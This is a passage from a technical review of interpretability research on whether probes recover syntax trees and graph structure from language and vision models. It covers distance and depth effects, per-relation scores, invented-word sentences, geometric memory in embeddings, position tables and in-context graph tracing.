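Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, warn that success on many easy dependencies can hide mistakes on a few hard ones. A probe's score on a sentence can also be a poor indicator of how the model handles that sentence. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in over 85 per cent of BLiMP's sets of sentence pairs, UUAS was much the same whether or not the model had judged the pair correctly.

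### Distance and depth

Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) scored edges one at a time. They trained distance probes and polar probes (which also encode the direction and label of each edge) on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. On natural sentences from the English Web Treebank, accuracy fell as the linked words got farther apart in the sentence and as the head got deeper in the tree. At depth 10, the probes did no better than raw distances between activations. Edges that deep are unusual in this treebank, where the longest path from root to leaf averages only 3.5 edges, so the probes had few to train on.

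Distance and depth often vary together in natural text. To vary them one at a time, the researchers generated 80,000 sentences from a small vocabulary, then checked whether the probes linked each subject to its verb. When adverbs came between the two, a separation of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the subject and verb were still only 1 apart in the syntax tree.

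To test depth, the researchers nested clauses inside one another, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject, "fox", is always next to its verb, "protects", but accuracy on this pair fell as the nesting increased. The probes did no better on it than raw activations, which the researchers attribute to the two words being adjacent.

In such a sentence, the most deeply embedded subject and verb are also the closest together. "Fox" is one word from "protects", "cat" is five from "chases", and "mouse" is nine from "moves". The probes were more accurate on the inner pairs, so distance mattered more than depth. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", every subject is next to its verb. Accuracy generally fell with depth in sentences like this, although the probes did better on the first and last clauses than on the middle ones.

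The training data may cause part of the bias towards nearby words, because many of its edges join adjacent words. Word order is also a fairly good guide to path distance across a whole sentence, so a map that partly reads word position will have a lower training error. But it will fail on sentences where word order doesn't match grammatical structure.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may encode syntax in a curved layout that a linear map distorts, or it may not encode distant links accurately. Their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. Training a probe on equal numbers of short and long links would at least test the effect of the training data.

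Overall, however, the probes recovered syntax more accurately than raw activations did, and far more accurately than a baseline that used only the distance between words in the sentence, so they were using more than word order.

### Interfering nouns

A single prepositional phrase can make the probes produce the wrong tree. In "The mouse by the cat moves", "cat" is next to the verb, but the subject is "mouse". For sentences like this, the polar probe produced more wrong trees than right ones. It tended to link "moves" to both nouns, which rules out the correct link between "mouse" and "cat" because a tree can't contain a loop. It also tended to miss the link between "by" and "cat". The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large, which reads the whole sentence at once. The BERT-large trees in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* looked better, but there were only a handful of them.

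The polar probe made more mistakes when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when one was singular and the other plural. It also made more mistakes when the verb had the wrong form, as in "The mouse by the cat move". People are also more easily misled by a nearby noun when the verb form is wrong, but Diego-Simón and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial because a phrase this simple wouldn't confuse a person.

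Earlier studies, cited by Diego-Simón and colleagues, found that a second noun with the same number as the subject makes language models more confident about which form of the verb comes next. Such sentences are easier for the model even though the probe does worse on them. A probe's failure to link a subject to its verb is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents the subject.

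### Scores for each grammatical relation

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) breaks UUAS down by grammatical relation. Its undirected attachment score by label (UASL) for a relation λ is

UASL(λ) = true edges labelled λ that the probe recovers / all true edges labelled λ

The probe isn't trained on the dependency labels. If every edge counts equally, UUAS is the average of the scores for each label, weighted by the number of edges with that label.

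The study trained 64-row distance probes on the Penn Treebank for five models: BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3-base, ModernBERT-base, GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B. Their best UUAS ranged from 76.2 per cent for ModernBERT-base to 81.5 for BERT-base. The table shows how well the probe recovered some of the relations in BERT-base, with the distance that covers 90 per cent of each relation's links (1 means adjacent words):

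| Relation | Example of a linked pair | Edges in training data | 90% of links span at most | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | "as" and "well" in "as well as" | 1,393 | 1 | Among the best |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" and "eaten" | 7,448 | 2 | Among the best |
| Expletive | "there" and "is" | 855 | 4 | Among the best |
| Adjective | "red" and "car" | 60,276 | 2 | Upper middle |
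| Relative clause | "chef" and "ran" in the chef sentence | 7,686 | 9 | Lower middle |
| Coordination | "bread" and "cheese" in "bread and cheese" | 24,378 | 13 | Lower middle |
| Parataxis | "leave" and "runs" in "Leave early: the train runs at noon" | 1,643 | 17 | Among the worst |
| Adverbial clause | "left" and "rang" in "She left when the bell rang" | 6,210 | 17 | Among the worst |

Frequency doesn't explain these differences. Expletives are about half as common as parataxis in the training data, and adverbial clauses are nearly as common as passive auxiliaries. Distance explains more. For many relations, the score at a distance of δ words roughly follows

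UASL = a + b ln δ

where a and b are fitted separately for each relation and layer, and b is usually negative. Under this formula, moving from one word apart to two costs as much as moving from eight to sixteen. The typical fit, as the median share of variance explained, ranged from 0.59 in DeBERTa-v3-base to 0.78 in BERT-base.

A longer gap between words doesn't lower the probe's score on every type of relation. In "I think he needs cookies", "needs" heads a clause that is the object of "think". Links of this kind span the widest range of distances, yet the probe's score on them barely changed with distance.

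The variety of a relation's heads also matters. The study measures it with a version of entropy that treats similar words as partly the same:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have x as their head, and Z(x, y) is the cosine between the vectors for x and y, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a relation has two heads, each on half of its edges. H is 1 bit if their vectors are perpendicular, 0.42 bits if their cosine is 0.5, and 0 if they point in the same direction.

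A regression over 42 relations then predicts the BERT-base scores:

UASL ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 × mean log distance + 0.163 × spread of log distance − 0.082 × H

The three predictors, with spread measured as the standard deviation, explain 74 per cent of the variation between relations. If the logarithm is natural, as in the formula for decay, doubling every distance in a relation lowers its predicted score by about 17 percentage points, and each extra bit of variety lowers it by 8 points. Spread raises the predicted score because, for a given mean, relations with more spread tend to include more very short links. All three effects went in the same direction in the other four models, though the effect of spread wasn't statistically significant in ModernBERT-base.

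The paper infers that the models' grasp of grammar is less abstract than it could be, because a fully abstract relation would be represented the same way whichever words it connected. That is plausible, but the probe may also be responsible. It uses one linear map for all head words, which could be harder to fit when their vectors differ greatly, even if the model treats the relation uniformly. The variety of dependents had no comparable effect. The paper conjectures that this is because attention heads that track syntax mostly attend from a dependent to its head word, so a model may identify a relation by finding the right head word.

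As a control, the study probed a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with words in random order. This model's UUAS never exceeded 9.3 per cent. Distance had almost no effect on its scores, with a coefficient of −0.002, and the three predictors together explained only 20 per cent of the variation. The study concludes that the earlier patterns don't come from the treebank or the scoring method alone.

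This control is weaker than it looks, because the probe recovered almost no structure from the shuffled model, and its score therefore had little room to fall with distance. Even a random tree would recover about 9 per cent of the edges in a 22-word sentence. An untrained network that still mixes in context would be a better control, because probes recover a fair part of the tree from such networks. If their scores fell with distance in the same way, the pattern wouldn't depend on what a model had learned about grammar.

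### Sentences of invented words

The effect of head variety suggests that probes depend on particular words as well as on structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested this by removing most of the meaning from the test sentences. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the English Web Treebank with invented words, wherever they had one with the right grammatical form. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The chef sentence might become "The plench who ran to the snade was out of frunt". Its tree is unchanged, and a reader can still tell that the plench was the one out of frunt.

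They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The first was the distance probe, scored by rank correlation. The second, scored by UUAS, was the simple parser from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, which learns the same kind of matrix but is trained directly to predict the correct tree.

On the Jabberwocky sentences, the parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. The parser still beat the baselines, and for BERT it scored 20.4 points higher than a parser trained on context-free word vectors and word positions.

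The distance probe started with a smaller lead over its baseline. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a "majority" tree, which ignores the words and uses the edges most common in sentences of the same length. BERT's lead in rank correlation over this tree fell from 0.078 on ordinary sentences to 0.037 on sentences with made-up words, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 scored by a baseline that links each word to the next.

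A tree chosen without looking at the words does well partly because there are few possible unlabelled, undirected trees. Five words can form only 125, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and 36 possible labels raises the number to just over a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. A probe trained on ordinary sentences can learn to use clues from meaning, and it will then do worse without them even if the model has encoded the tree. Training the probe on Jabberwocky sentences would be a fairer test, but they had too few invented words to do this. The models had also probably never seen most of these words, and would split many of them into unusual tokens. Some of the drop in the probe's score may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from missing meaning.

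Diego-Simón and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They measured each word's surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives the word in context. In natural text, the surprisal of the head or the dependent made little or no difference to the probes' accuracy. In constructed sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly with the head's surprisal and fell slightly with the dependent's.

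Both results can be true because a word can be unexpected but still familiar. In "The chef fried the piano", "piano" is surprising, but a model has seen the word many times and can represent it as a noun. With an invented word, the model has only the spelling and context. The surprisal test also compared edges within largely normal sentences, while the Jabberwocky test removed familiar words throughout. The probes may therefore depend on words being familiar but not on how likely they are in context.

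Nonsensical sentences made of real words, such as Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", would help test this explanation. If probes did well on these but poorly on sentences with invented words, the problem would be unfamiliar vocabulary. If they did poorly on both, they would depend on the words making sense together, and low surprisal in ordinary text would be a poor measure of that.

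### Which tree counts as correct

A probe may also score poorly because its target trees follow a syntactic formalism that suits it badly. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) compared Universal Dependencies (UD) with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which more often treats function words as heads. In the UD tree for "The dog has chased the cat from the room", "chased" is the root and "room" attaches directly to it, so "room" has depth 1. In the SUD tree, "has" is the root, "chased" attaches to "has", "from" to "chased", and "room" to "from", so "room" has depth 3.

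The study trained distance and depth probes on treebanks for 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language. It measured the share of words for which the probes found the right head. In BERT, UD was ahead by an average of 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe used a learned average of all layers. The gap varied widely between languages:

| Language | Prepositions and postpositions (% of words) | Average tree height, UD | Average tree height, SUD | Scheme with the higher score |
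|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25 | 4.4 | 8.2 | UD, by over 10 points in the best layers |
| Italian | 14 | 4.2 | 6.3 | UD, by over 10 points in the best layers |
| Basque | 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | SUD, mainly in early and late layers |
| Turkish | 3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | SUD, mainly in early and late layers |

Tree height, the longest path from the root to any word, accounts for much of UD's lead over SUD. Across the languages, the correlation between the extra height of SUD trees and UD's lead was 0.82. The distance between linked words can't explain the lead, because links are slightly longer on average in UD (3.14 words, against 3.00 in SUD), so a bias towards nearby words should have favoured SUD.

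The probe may score higher on UD than on SUD because UD trees are flatter, rather than because BERT's syntax resembles UD. Taller trees contain longer paths, and in the perpendicular layout described earlier, the error from imperfectly perpendicular edges grows with path length. When the researchers trained full parsers, which adjusted BERT's own weights, the average scores were 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. BERT can evidently support either scheme, and the gap appears only when a fixed linear map has to reproduce distances and depths. Comparing UD with a scheme that has equally tall trees but different attachments would help show which explanation is right.

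*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) asks instead whether models encode distinctions that UD leaves out. It trained distance probes on a UD treebank for 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then applied them to questions in which the path distance between the lower subject and its verb is always 1 in the intended parse:

| Question | Probed pair | Words between | Probe distance, relative to the first question |
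|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | "him", "eat" | none | – |
| What did she expect him to eat? | "him", "eat" | "to" | 0.08 to 0.31 longer |
| What did she think he ate? | "he", "ate" | none | 0.10 to 0.29 shorter |

The ranges cover the typical result for each of the 13 models. The extra word "to" could explain why the distance is longer in the second question, but word distance can't explain why it is shorter in the third.

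The paper's explanation comes from Chomsky's minimalist theory, in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases. In the third question, "he ate" forms a complete clause with its own tense, and the paper assumes that a model represents words inside a completed phase as closer together, although the theory does not cover vectors. The theory also places a phase boundary between subject and verb in both the second and third questions, which should increase the distance between them. The paper therefore has to assume that the shared clause in the third question reduces this distance more than the boundary increases it.

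A control compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?", which have the same main verb. The distance was again larger with "him to eat" in all 13 models, but the word "to" could also have caused that difference. The stronger evidence, a shorter distance than in the "see him eat" questions, disappeared in four of the models.

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention that left the words unchanged. The researchers replaced the activation for "expect" in one question with the activation for "think" from another. On their account, this should bring "him" and "eat" closer together but move "what" and "him" apart, because an additional phase boundary would now separate "what" from "him". The reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. Swapping in a verb of the same type had smaller effects,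 with no consistent direction. The result shows that the main verb affects how the model represents the later words, though the study didn't test whether this changes the model's output.

The paper concludes that UD scores give only a lower bound on the syntax in a model's vectors. But UD itself might explain part of the result. As the paper acknowledges, some analyses attach "him" to the main verb, as the object of "see" or "expect", which would put it two edges from "eat". The paper checked the distances with an automatic parser, not against how annotators treated similar sentences in the treebank used to train the probes. If the annotators attached "him" to the main verb, the probes would have learned to place "he" closer to its verb than "him".

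The alternative analysis wouldn't explain the results for "what". It puts "what" three edges from "him" in the first two questions and two edges from "he" in the third, yet in every model the probes placed "what" farthest from the pronoun in the third question. How the treebank annotates sentences like "She saw him eat" would show whether the objection applies to the subject and verb.

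## Graphs stored in weights

A researcher who trains a small model on an invented graph knows every edge, whereas linguists disagree about the right tree for a sentence. If no input contains the whole graph, the model has to store it in its weights. The researcher can then probe the embedding table. The vectors in the table are the same for every input, so their geometry reflects only their starting values and training.

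An untrained embedding table usually holds unrelated random vectors, whereas the activations of an untrained network can already be similar for adjacent words. The drawback of studying weights is that a model has only one table and often only one graph, so there are no new sentences on which to test a learned probe. Studies of weights therefore mostly compare the vectors directly.

### Two ways to memorize a graph

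Suppose a network learns the path A – B – C – D from its edges alone. Given B, it should predict A or C as the next token. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of storing such a graph. Let Φ(u) be the vector for node u, and let f(u)[v] be the network's score for v as the token after u.

In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary, and a matrix W in a later layer stores which pairs go together:

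f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), with W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all edges (a, b)

In geometric memory, the closeness of the vectors shows the graph, including how far apart unlinked nodes are. In the simplest case,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)·Φ(v)

In an associative version of the path, A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. W has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere, so the network scores every edge correctly. But the dot product of any two different vectors is 0, so a raw comparison reveals no edges. In a geometric version, the nodes are unit vectors at angles of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The dot product is 0.71 for neighbours, 0 for nodes two steps apart, and −0.71 for A and D, so a raw comparison recovers the whole path.

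A null result from a raw dot product therefore doesn't show that the graph is absent. A bilinear probe could learn W, but it could fit any other graph on these four nodes just as well. The network's predictions are a better check. If the network scores A and C highest after B, but the dot product doesn't recover the graph, the graph is probably in the other weights.

A perfect NDCG score can mislead too. For example, the path graph A-B-C-D can be embedded with one dimension per edge, so that A = (1, 0, 0), B = (1, 1, 0), C = (0, 1, 1) and D = (0, 0, 1). Neighbours then have a dot product of 1 and all other pairs have 0. Every node's neighbours rank first, but the dot products don't show that D is farther from A than C is. A rank correlation over all pairs would reveal this.

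### Finding a path in one step

In their main experiments, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used path-star graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. They trained networks on every edge, in both directions, as two-token sequences. They also trained the networks to output the whole path from the root when given its last node (the leaf), using three-quarters of the paths for training and the rest for testing.

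The first step is the hard one, because the root has up to 10,000 neighbours and only one leads to the leaf. To isolate this step, the researchers trained networks to predict the first node alone. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, both a transformer and Mamba did so for unseen paths with accuracy as high as 100 per cent. (Transformers fail at the same task on far smaller graphs when the graph is in the prompt.)

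With associative memory, the network would have to look up the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on back to the root, and it would get feedback only on the final answer. This should be very hard to learn, and a transformer with its token vectors frozen at random values failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. With geometric memory, one comparison can be enough. If all nodes on a path have similar vectors, the answer is the root's neighbour whose vector is most similar to the leaf's.

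To check for this layout, the researchers drew a heatmap of the cosine distance between each path's leaf and every path's first node. They judged by eye that it had a clear diagonal, meaning that each leaf was closest to the first node of its own path. They could have quantified this by ranking the first nodes by their similarity to each leaf and reporting the mean reciprocal rank of the matching first node.

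The diagonal also appeared in networks trained only on edges, so the layout can arise without practice at finding paths. It was stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. With further training on path-finding, the transformer briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before its performance collapsed. On these large graphs, the transformer needed the edges in both directions.

### Where the layout comes from

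The researchers also trained networks on the edges of four small graphs, including a 4 × 4 grid and a ring of 15 nodes. A transformer, Mamba and a plain feed-forward network all learned vectors that reflected the graph. In the transformer's table for the ring, for example, a node's cosine similarity to the other nodes fell gradually towards the opposite side.

The cleanest layouts came from a simplified form of Node2Vec, a method that gives the nodes of a graph vectors. This version consists of nothing but a table, and it scores each pair by dot product, so it has no W in which to store a lookup. Each training step changes the table V by

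ΔV = ηCV, with C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

Here η is the step size, and P holds the model's predicted probabilities. A is the adjacency matrix and D holds each node's number of neighbours, so D⁻¹A holds the correct probabilities, which are equal for all of a node's neighbours.

We can understand this update through the graph's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a number to each node so that replacing each number with the average of its neighbours' numbers multiplies every number by the same factor, λ. On the ring, the eigenvectors are waves, and a wave with k cycles has λ = cos(24k°), which is 0.91 for one cycle and −0.98 for seven.

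At the start, the vectors are random and nearly perpendicular. If they are also long enough, the model predicts that each node follows itself, so P is close to the identity matrix. C then multiplies each wave by 2λ − 2, which is −0.17 for one cycle and −3.96 for seven. The seven-cycle wave therefore shrinks about 23 times as fast as the one-cycle wave. As the rapid waves die out, P changes, and C's effect on the slowest waves approaches zero, so they stop shrinking.

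The remaining sine and cosine have one cycle each and place the nodes on a circle. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.91, nodes two steps apart have 0.67, and nodes seven steps apart have −0.98. In training, two nodes appeared together only if they shared an edge, yet the model's table represents the whole ring. The model had 100 dimensions for 15 nodes, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the two-dimensional layout.

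In other graphs, too, the leading eigenvectors change slowly from node to node and so reflect the graph's overall shape. The explanation is only partly proved, because it assumes the eigenvectors stay the same throughout training, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed but didn't derive. They conjecture that transformers have the same tendency, mixed with some associative storage.

### When neighbours point apart

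A purely geometric network tends to wrongly predict that a node follows itself, because a vector's dot product with itself is large. Networks with extra layers, or with separate tables for input and output, can correct this by also using eigenvectors with negative λ. These eigenvectors alternate in sign from one node to the next, which pushes neighbours apart.

The four-node path shows what this does to a probe. One exact way to store it is Φ(u)ᵀΛΦ(v), where Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, −1 and −1. The vectors come from the graph's own eigenvectors, so the storage is geometric in a broad sense. But their raw dot products are misleading:

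| Pair | Associative | Geometric | Geometric with negative directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Two steps apart | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Three steps apart | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |

In the last column, B's closest match is D, which ranks ahead of both of B's neighbours. The NDCG averages 0.63 over the four nodes, compared with 0.79 for random orders. A score consistently below chance is therefore a sign of structure, which is another reason not to set negative adjusted scores to zero.

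Two findings support this account. Adding self-edges to the training data, so that a node could follow itself, mostly removed the alternating pattern. A measure that allows for negative directions also found graphs that are hard to see in raw similarities. To compute this measure, the researchers replaced the middle layer of a feed-forward network with one that could only stretch or flip each of the table's main directions. They then calculated the geometric margin, which is the smallest gap between a neighbour's score and a non-neighbour's. If the margin is positive, the table itself encodes the graph. A negative margin is inconclusive, because a different set of stretches might give a positive one.

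On a ring graph, one network had a margin of 7.87. A second network with the same architecture started from larger random vectors and trained with a learning rate 100 times lower. Its margin was −0.75 and its vectors were nearly perpendicular, which indicates associative storage. Geometric memory is therefore common in these experiments but not inevitable.

### Why not just a lookup table?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several reasons why training might favour geometry, and none was sufficient. The networks developed a geometric layout without path-finding practice. They had enough capacity for a lookup, since the same small networks could fit the edges with their token vectors frozen. The lookup wasn't harder to learn, either. In a wide network, it formed in two training steps, while a geometric layout took about 100.

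Brevity also fails to explain why a network would store a graph as a geometry rather than a lookup table. A lookup table needs about log₂ n bits for each edge in a graph of n nodes, so the 15-node ring takes 59 bits in one direction or 117 in both. A two-dimensional layout needs about 87 bits by the paper's estimate. Geometry could therefore save space when the network has to learn both directions, but on small graphs it also appeared when the training data contained only one.

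The paper leaves the question open. Results from the two ring networks suggest that the scale of the starting vectors and the learning rate are part of the answer, and the researchers found that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also favoured geometry. All the evidence comes from invented graphs and fairly small networks trained from scratch. It is unclear whether language models store facts about people and places in the same way.

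### A map of all mazes, but not of one

If a table can hold only what is true of every input, a maze-solving model should store the grid in its table and each maze's walls in its activations. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) found this division. Each square of the grid was one token. The transformer received the maze's open connections in random order, followed by a start and a target, and had to write out the shortest path.

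To examine the table, the researchers plotted the distance between two squares' vectors against the distance between the squares on the grid. For both, they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension. The two were correlated only over short distances. The paper shows this in plots, without a summary score or a comparison with shuffled vectors. The pattern probably comes from the list of connections, which pairs only adjacent squares.

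To decode the walls, the researchers used activations at the token just before the path, after the model had read the whole maze. They trained a separate linear probe for each side of each square to predict whether there was a wall. In the best maze-solving model, the probes were most accurate at layer 2 of 12. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent in the five models that solved mazes well and from which the maze could be decoded.

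That figure should be compared with a baseline, because the outer walls are always there. In a 6 × 6 maze, they are 24 of the squares' 144 sides. If the maze is a tree that reaches every square, 35 of its 60 internal boundaries, or 70 sides, are open. A probe that always predicted walls outside and openings inside would be right 65 per cent of the time. The results are well above this. But all the probes read a single vector, so the results show that the maze can be decoded, but not that connected squares have similar vectors.

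A smaller model, trained on mazes without forks, had the grid in its table but no clear linear representation of the walls. It still produced a path that crossed no walls in 54 per cent of test mazes without forks. How a network represents space can also depend on its architecture. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports on networks trained to predict random walks that had to end at a set place. The walker's position was easy to read from a transformer's activations straight after attention. Recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well without a separate stage of this kind.

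### Why a grid of points curves

Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space*, recovered a grid from models trained on a different task: locating hidden points from statements such as "B is the midpoint of A and C" or "these four points form a square". Each grid position was a label with its own vector and no coordinates, but training arranged these vectors into a grid. This happened on a 20 × 20 grid in a graph neural network, which passes messages between linked items, and on a 10 × 10 grid in a transformer.

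The researchers judged the match mostly by eye, from plots. UMAP, which is designed to keep nearby points together, showed a flat grid. Principal component analysis, which projects the vectors onto the directions of greatest variance, showed a curved cup. They also measured curvature and how flat small patches of the grid were, but neither measurement tests whether each position's nearest vectors belong to its true neighbours. NDCG or a rank correlation would have tested this directly.

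The curve probably has a simple cause. To choose a position, the model takes the dot product of an activation x with every position's vector and picks the largest. Suppose three positions lie on a straight line, with the middle vector m halfway between a and b. Then

x·m = (x·a + x·b)/2

so m can never score higher than both a and b. On a perfectly flat grid, only the four corners could ever be the unique top choice. Bending the grid outwards lets every position win for some x.

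One experiment fits this explanation. When Mojžíšek and colleagues started training from a flat grid, the vectors curved until they were about as curved as those that had started at random. Starting from the grid still made training faster, as the model reached 90 per cent accuracy within 10 passes through the data, compared with almost 50 passes from a random start. After 100 passes, the two performed equally well.

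### Position tables in vision transformers

The best-known graph stored in a model's weights is the grid of patch positions in a vision transformer. Attention ignores the order of its inputs, so many of these models add a position vector to each patch's embedding. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches has a 14 × 14 grid of positions, so the table of position vectors has 196 rows. When the table is learned, nothing specifies which rows belong to adjacent patches. But adjacent patches in photographs tend to look alike, and after training, the cosine similarity between two rows tends to fall with the distance between their positions on the grid.

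Chowdhury, Rahman and Taki (2025) measured how closely several schemes follow this pattern in *LOOPE*. For each position, they averaged its cosine similarity with all the positions at each distance, then computed the Spearman correlation ρ between distance and average similarity. Their score is 1 − ρ, averaged over positions. A score of 2 means average similarity always falls with distance, and 1 means no correlation. A directed version computes the correlation separately in 60 directions.

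| Scheme | Undirected score | Directed score |
|---|---|---|
| A learned vector for each position | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| Fixed sine waves along the sequence of patches | 1.96 | 1.49 |
| Waves with learned frequencies | 1.96 | 1.52 |
| Sine waves along a curve that keeps nearby patches together | 1.97 | 1.29 |
| LOOPE, which adjusts that curve to each image | 1.97 | 1.29 |

The learned table scores lowest, but it is the best evidence of what training can produce, because a formula builds much of the grid into the other schemes. The learned table's undirected score corresponds to a correlation of −0.75, so training alone recovered much of the grid. Chowdhury and colleagues trained these tables from scratch inside networks that already had trained weights, so tables learned during full pretraining might score differently.

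The undirected score is easy to do well on because it averages before it correlates. Fixed sine waves encode only a patch's place in the sequence, where the patch directly below can be many steps away, yet they score 1.96. The directed score is unreliable on a 14 × 14 grid because each of the 60 directions contains only about three other positions on average, too few for a reliable correlation. NDCG with the four adjacent patches as neighbours would test more clearly whether the table contains the grid.

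A more regular table can help on one task and hurt on another. On photographs of pets, one transformer, DeiT-Base, reached 89.4 per cent accuracy with a learned table and 86.3 with fixed sine waves. Sine waves did better when the task depended on position alone. The researchers showed the same model three coloured patches on a black background and asked questions such as which of two patches was farther from the red one. Accuracy averaged 87.8 per cent with the learned table, 93.1 with sine waves and 59.4 with no position vectors.

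The training procedure also affects the geometry. In *Region-Aware Pretraining for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, Kim, Angelova and Kuo (2023) enlarged the 14 × 14 table to 64 × 64 during training, cut out a random region and shrank it back to 14 × 14, so that the model treated each image as part of a larger one. Judging from pictures of the resulting table, they report that it had "more symmetrical and diverse patterns" than one trained in the usual way. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the activations of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and found that information about position shrinks towards about two dimensions in the later layers.

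## Graphs learned from the prompt

A language model can also learn a graph that appears only in its prompt. The model's weights don't change as it reads, so anything it learns about the graph must be in its activations. Researchers can recover the graph by comparing the raw activations, but they disagree about why this works. The model may have inferred the graph and be using it, or the pattern may be a by-product of copying word pairs that appeared earlier.

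### A grid behind a list of words

At ICLR 2025, Park, Lee and colleagues introduced a task called in-context graph tracing. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid and joined each word to the ones directly beside, above and below it. A random walk on the grid produced a list of words, each a neighbour of the one before. Llama-3.1-8B received only this list and had to predict the next word. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours.

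To look for the grid, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 words of the prompt. They then projected the 16 averages onto their first two principal components. As the prompt grew, the points at layer 26 of 32 spread out into a grid, with neighbouring words side by side. Rings and hexagonal grids gave similar results, as did other Llama and Gemma models. "Apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of one ring. Their vectors were close together at layer 6, presumably because both are fruits, but almost opposite at layer 26.

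A strong association from training can remain alongside the new graph. Language models tend to place the days of the week on a ring in calendar order. When Park and colleagues joined the days into a different ring, the calendar ring still occupied the first two components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first and the new ring later. A plot of only the first two components would therefore have missed the new ring.

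### Dirichlet energy

To track the change without relying on plots, Park and colleagues computed the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. The researchers took this as a sign that the model learns the structure before it makes valid predictions.

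A low energy doesn't always mean that the vectors reflect the graph. The energy is zero if all the vectors coincide, but identical vectors can't show which words are neighbours. The energy also depends on the vectors' lengths. Halving every vector divides the energy by four but leaves every ranking of neighbours, and therefore the NDCG, unchanged. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) gives the example of two neighbours with values of 10 and 12, whose energy is 4. If the values shrink to 1 and 1.2, the energy falls to 0.04, although their relative difference is the same. Bison and Sperduti (2025), in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, warn that a vanishing energy in a graph neural network can likewise result from vectors shrinking rather than aligning.

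Park and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after standardizing the vectors. Identical vectors have a standard deviation of zero, so they can no longer get a low score, and shrinking every vector doesn't change the score. The results were similar but noisier, especially for rings.

Some later studies instead divide the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs. The 4 × 4 grid has 24 edges among 120 pairs, so unrelated vectors of equal length score 24/120 = 0.20. A flat, evenly spaced grid scores 0.0375, but so would a layout in which the four words in each column had identical vectors and the columns were evenly spaced along a line. That layout would lose half of the grid's structure, and its NDCG would be lower because the words in each column would tie. Normalized energy is therefore best reported with a ranking score.

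### Copying pairs of words

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) offers a simpler account of both the accuracy and the grid. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction circuits in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. These circuits combine two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each word to the next position, so an occurrence of "bird" may hold information about the "apple" before it. When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to positions that hold this information and makes the words there, such as "bird", more likely to come next. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so the copied word is always a valid answer, and the circuit doesn't need a map of the grid to produce it.

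To test this, Arditi used repeated random text to rank all 1,024 of Llama's attention heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads and like previous-token heads, then set the outputs of the top heads of each type to zero. Accuracy was about 0.90 with every head intact. It fell to about 0.60 without the top 4 induction heads and about 0.40 without the top 32. It fell below 0.60 without the top 2 previous-token heads and to about 0.30 without the top 32. Removing 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85.

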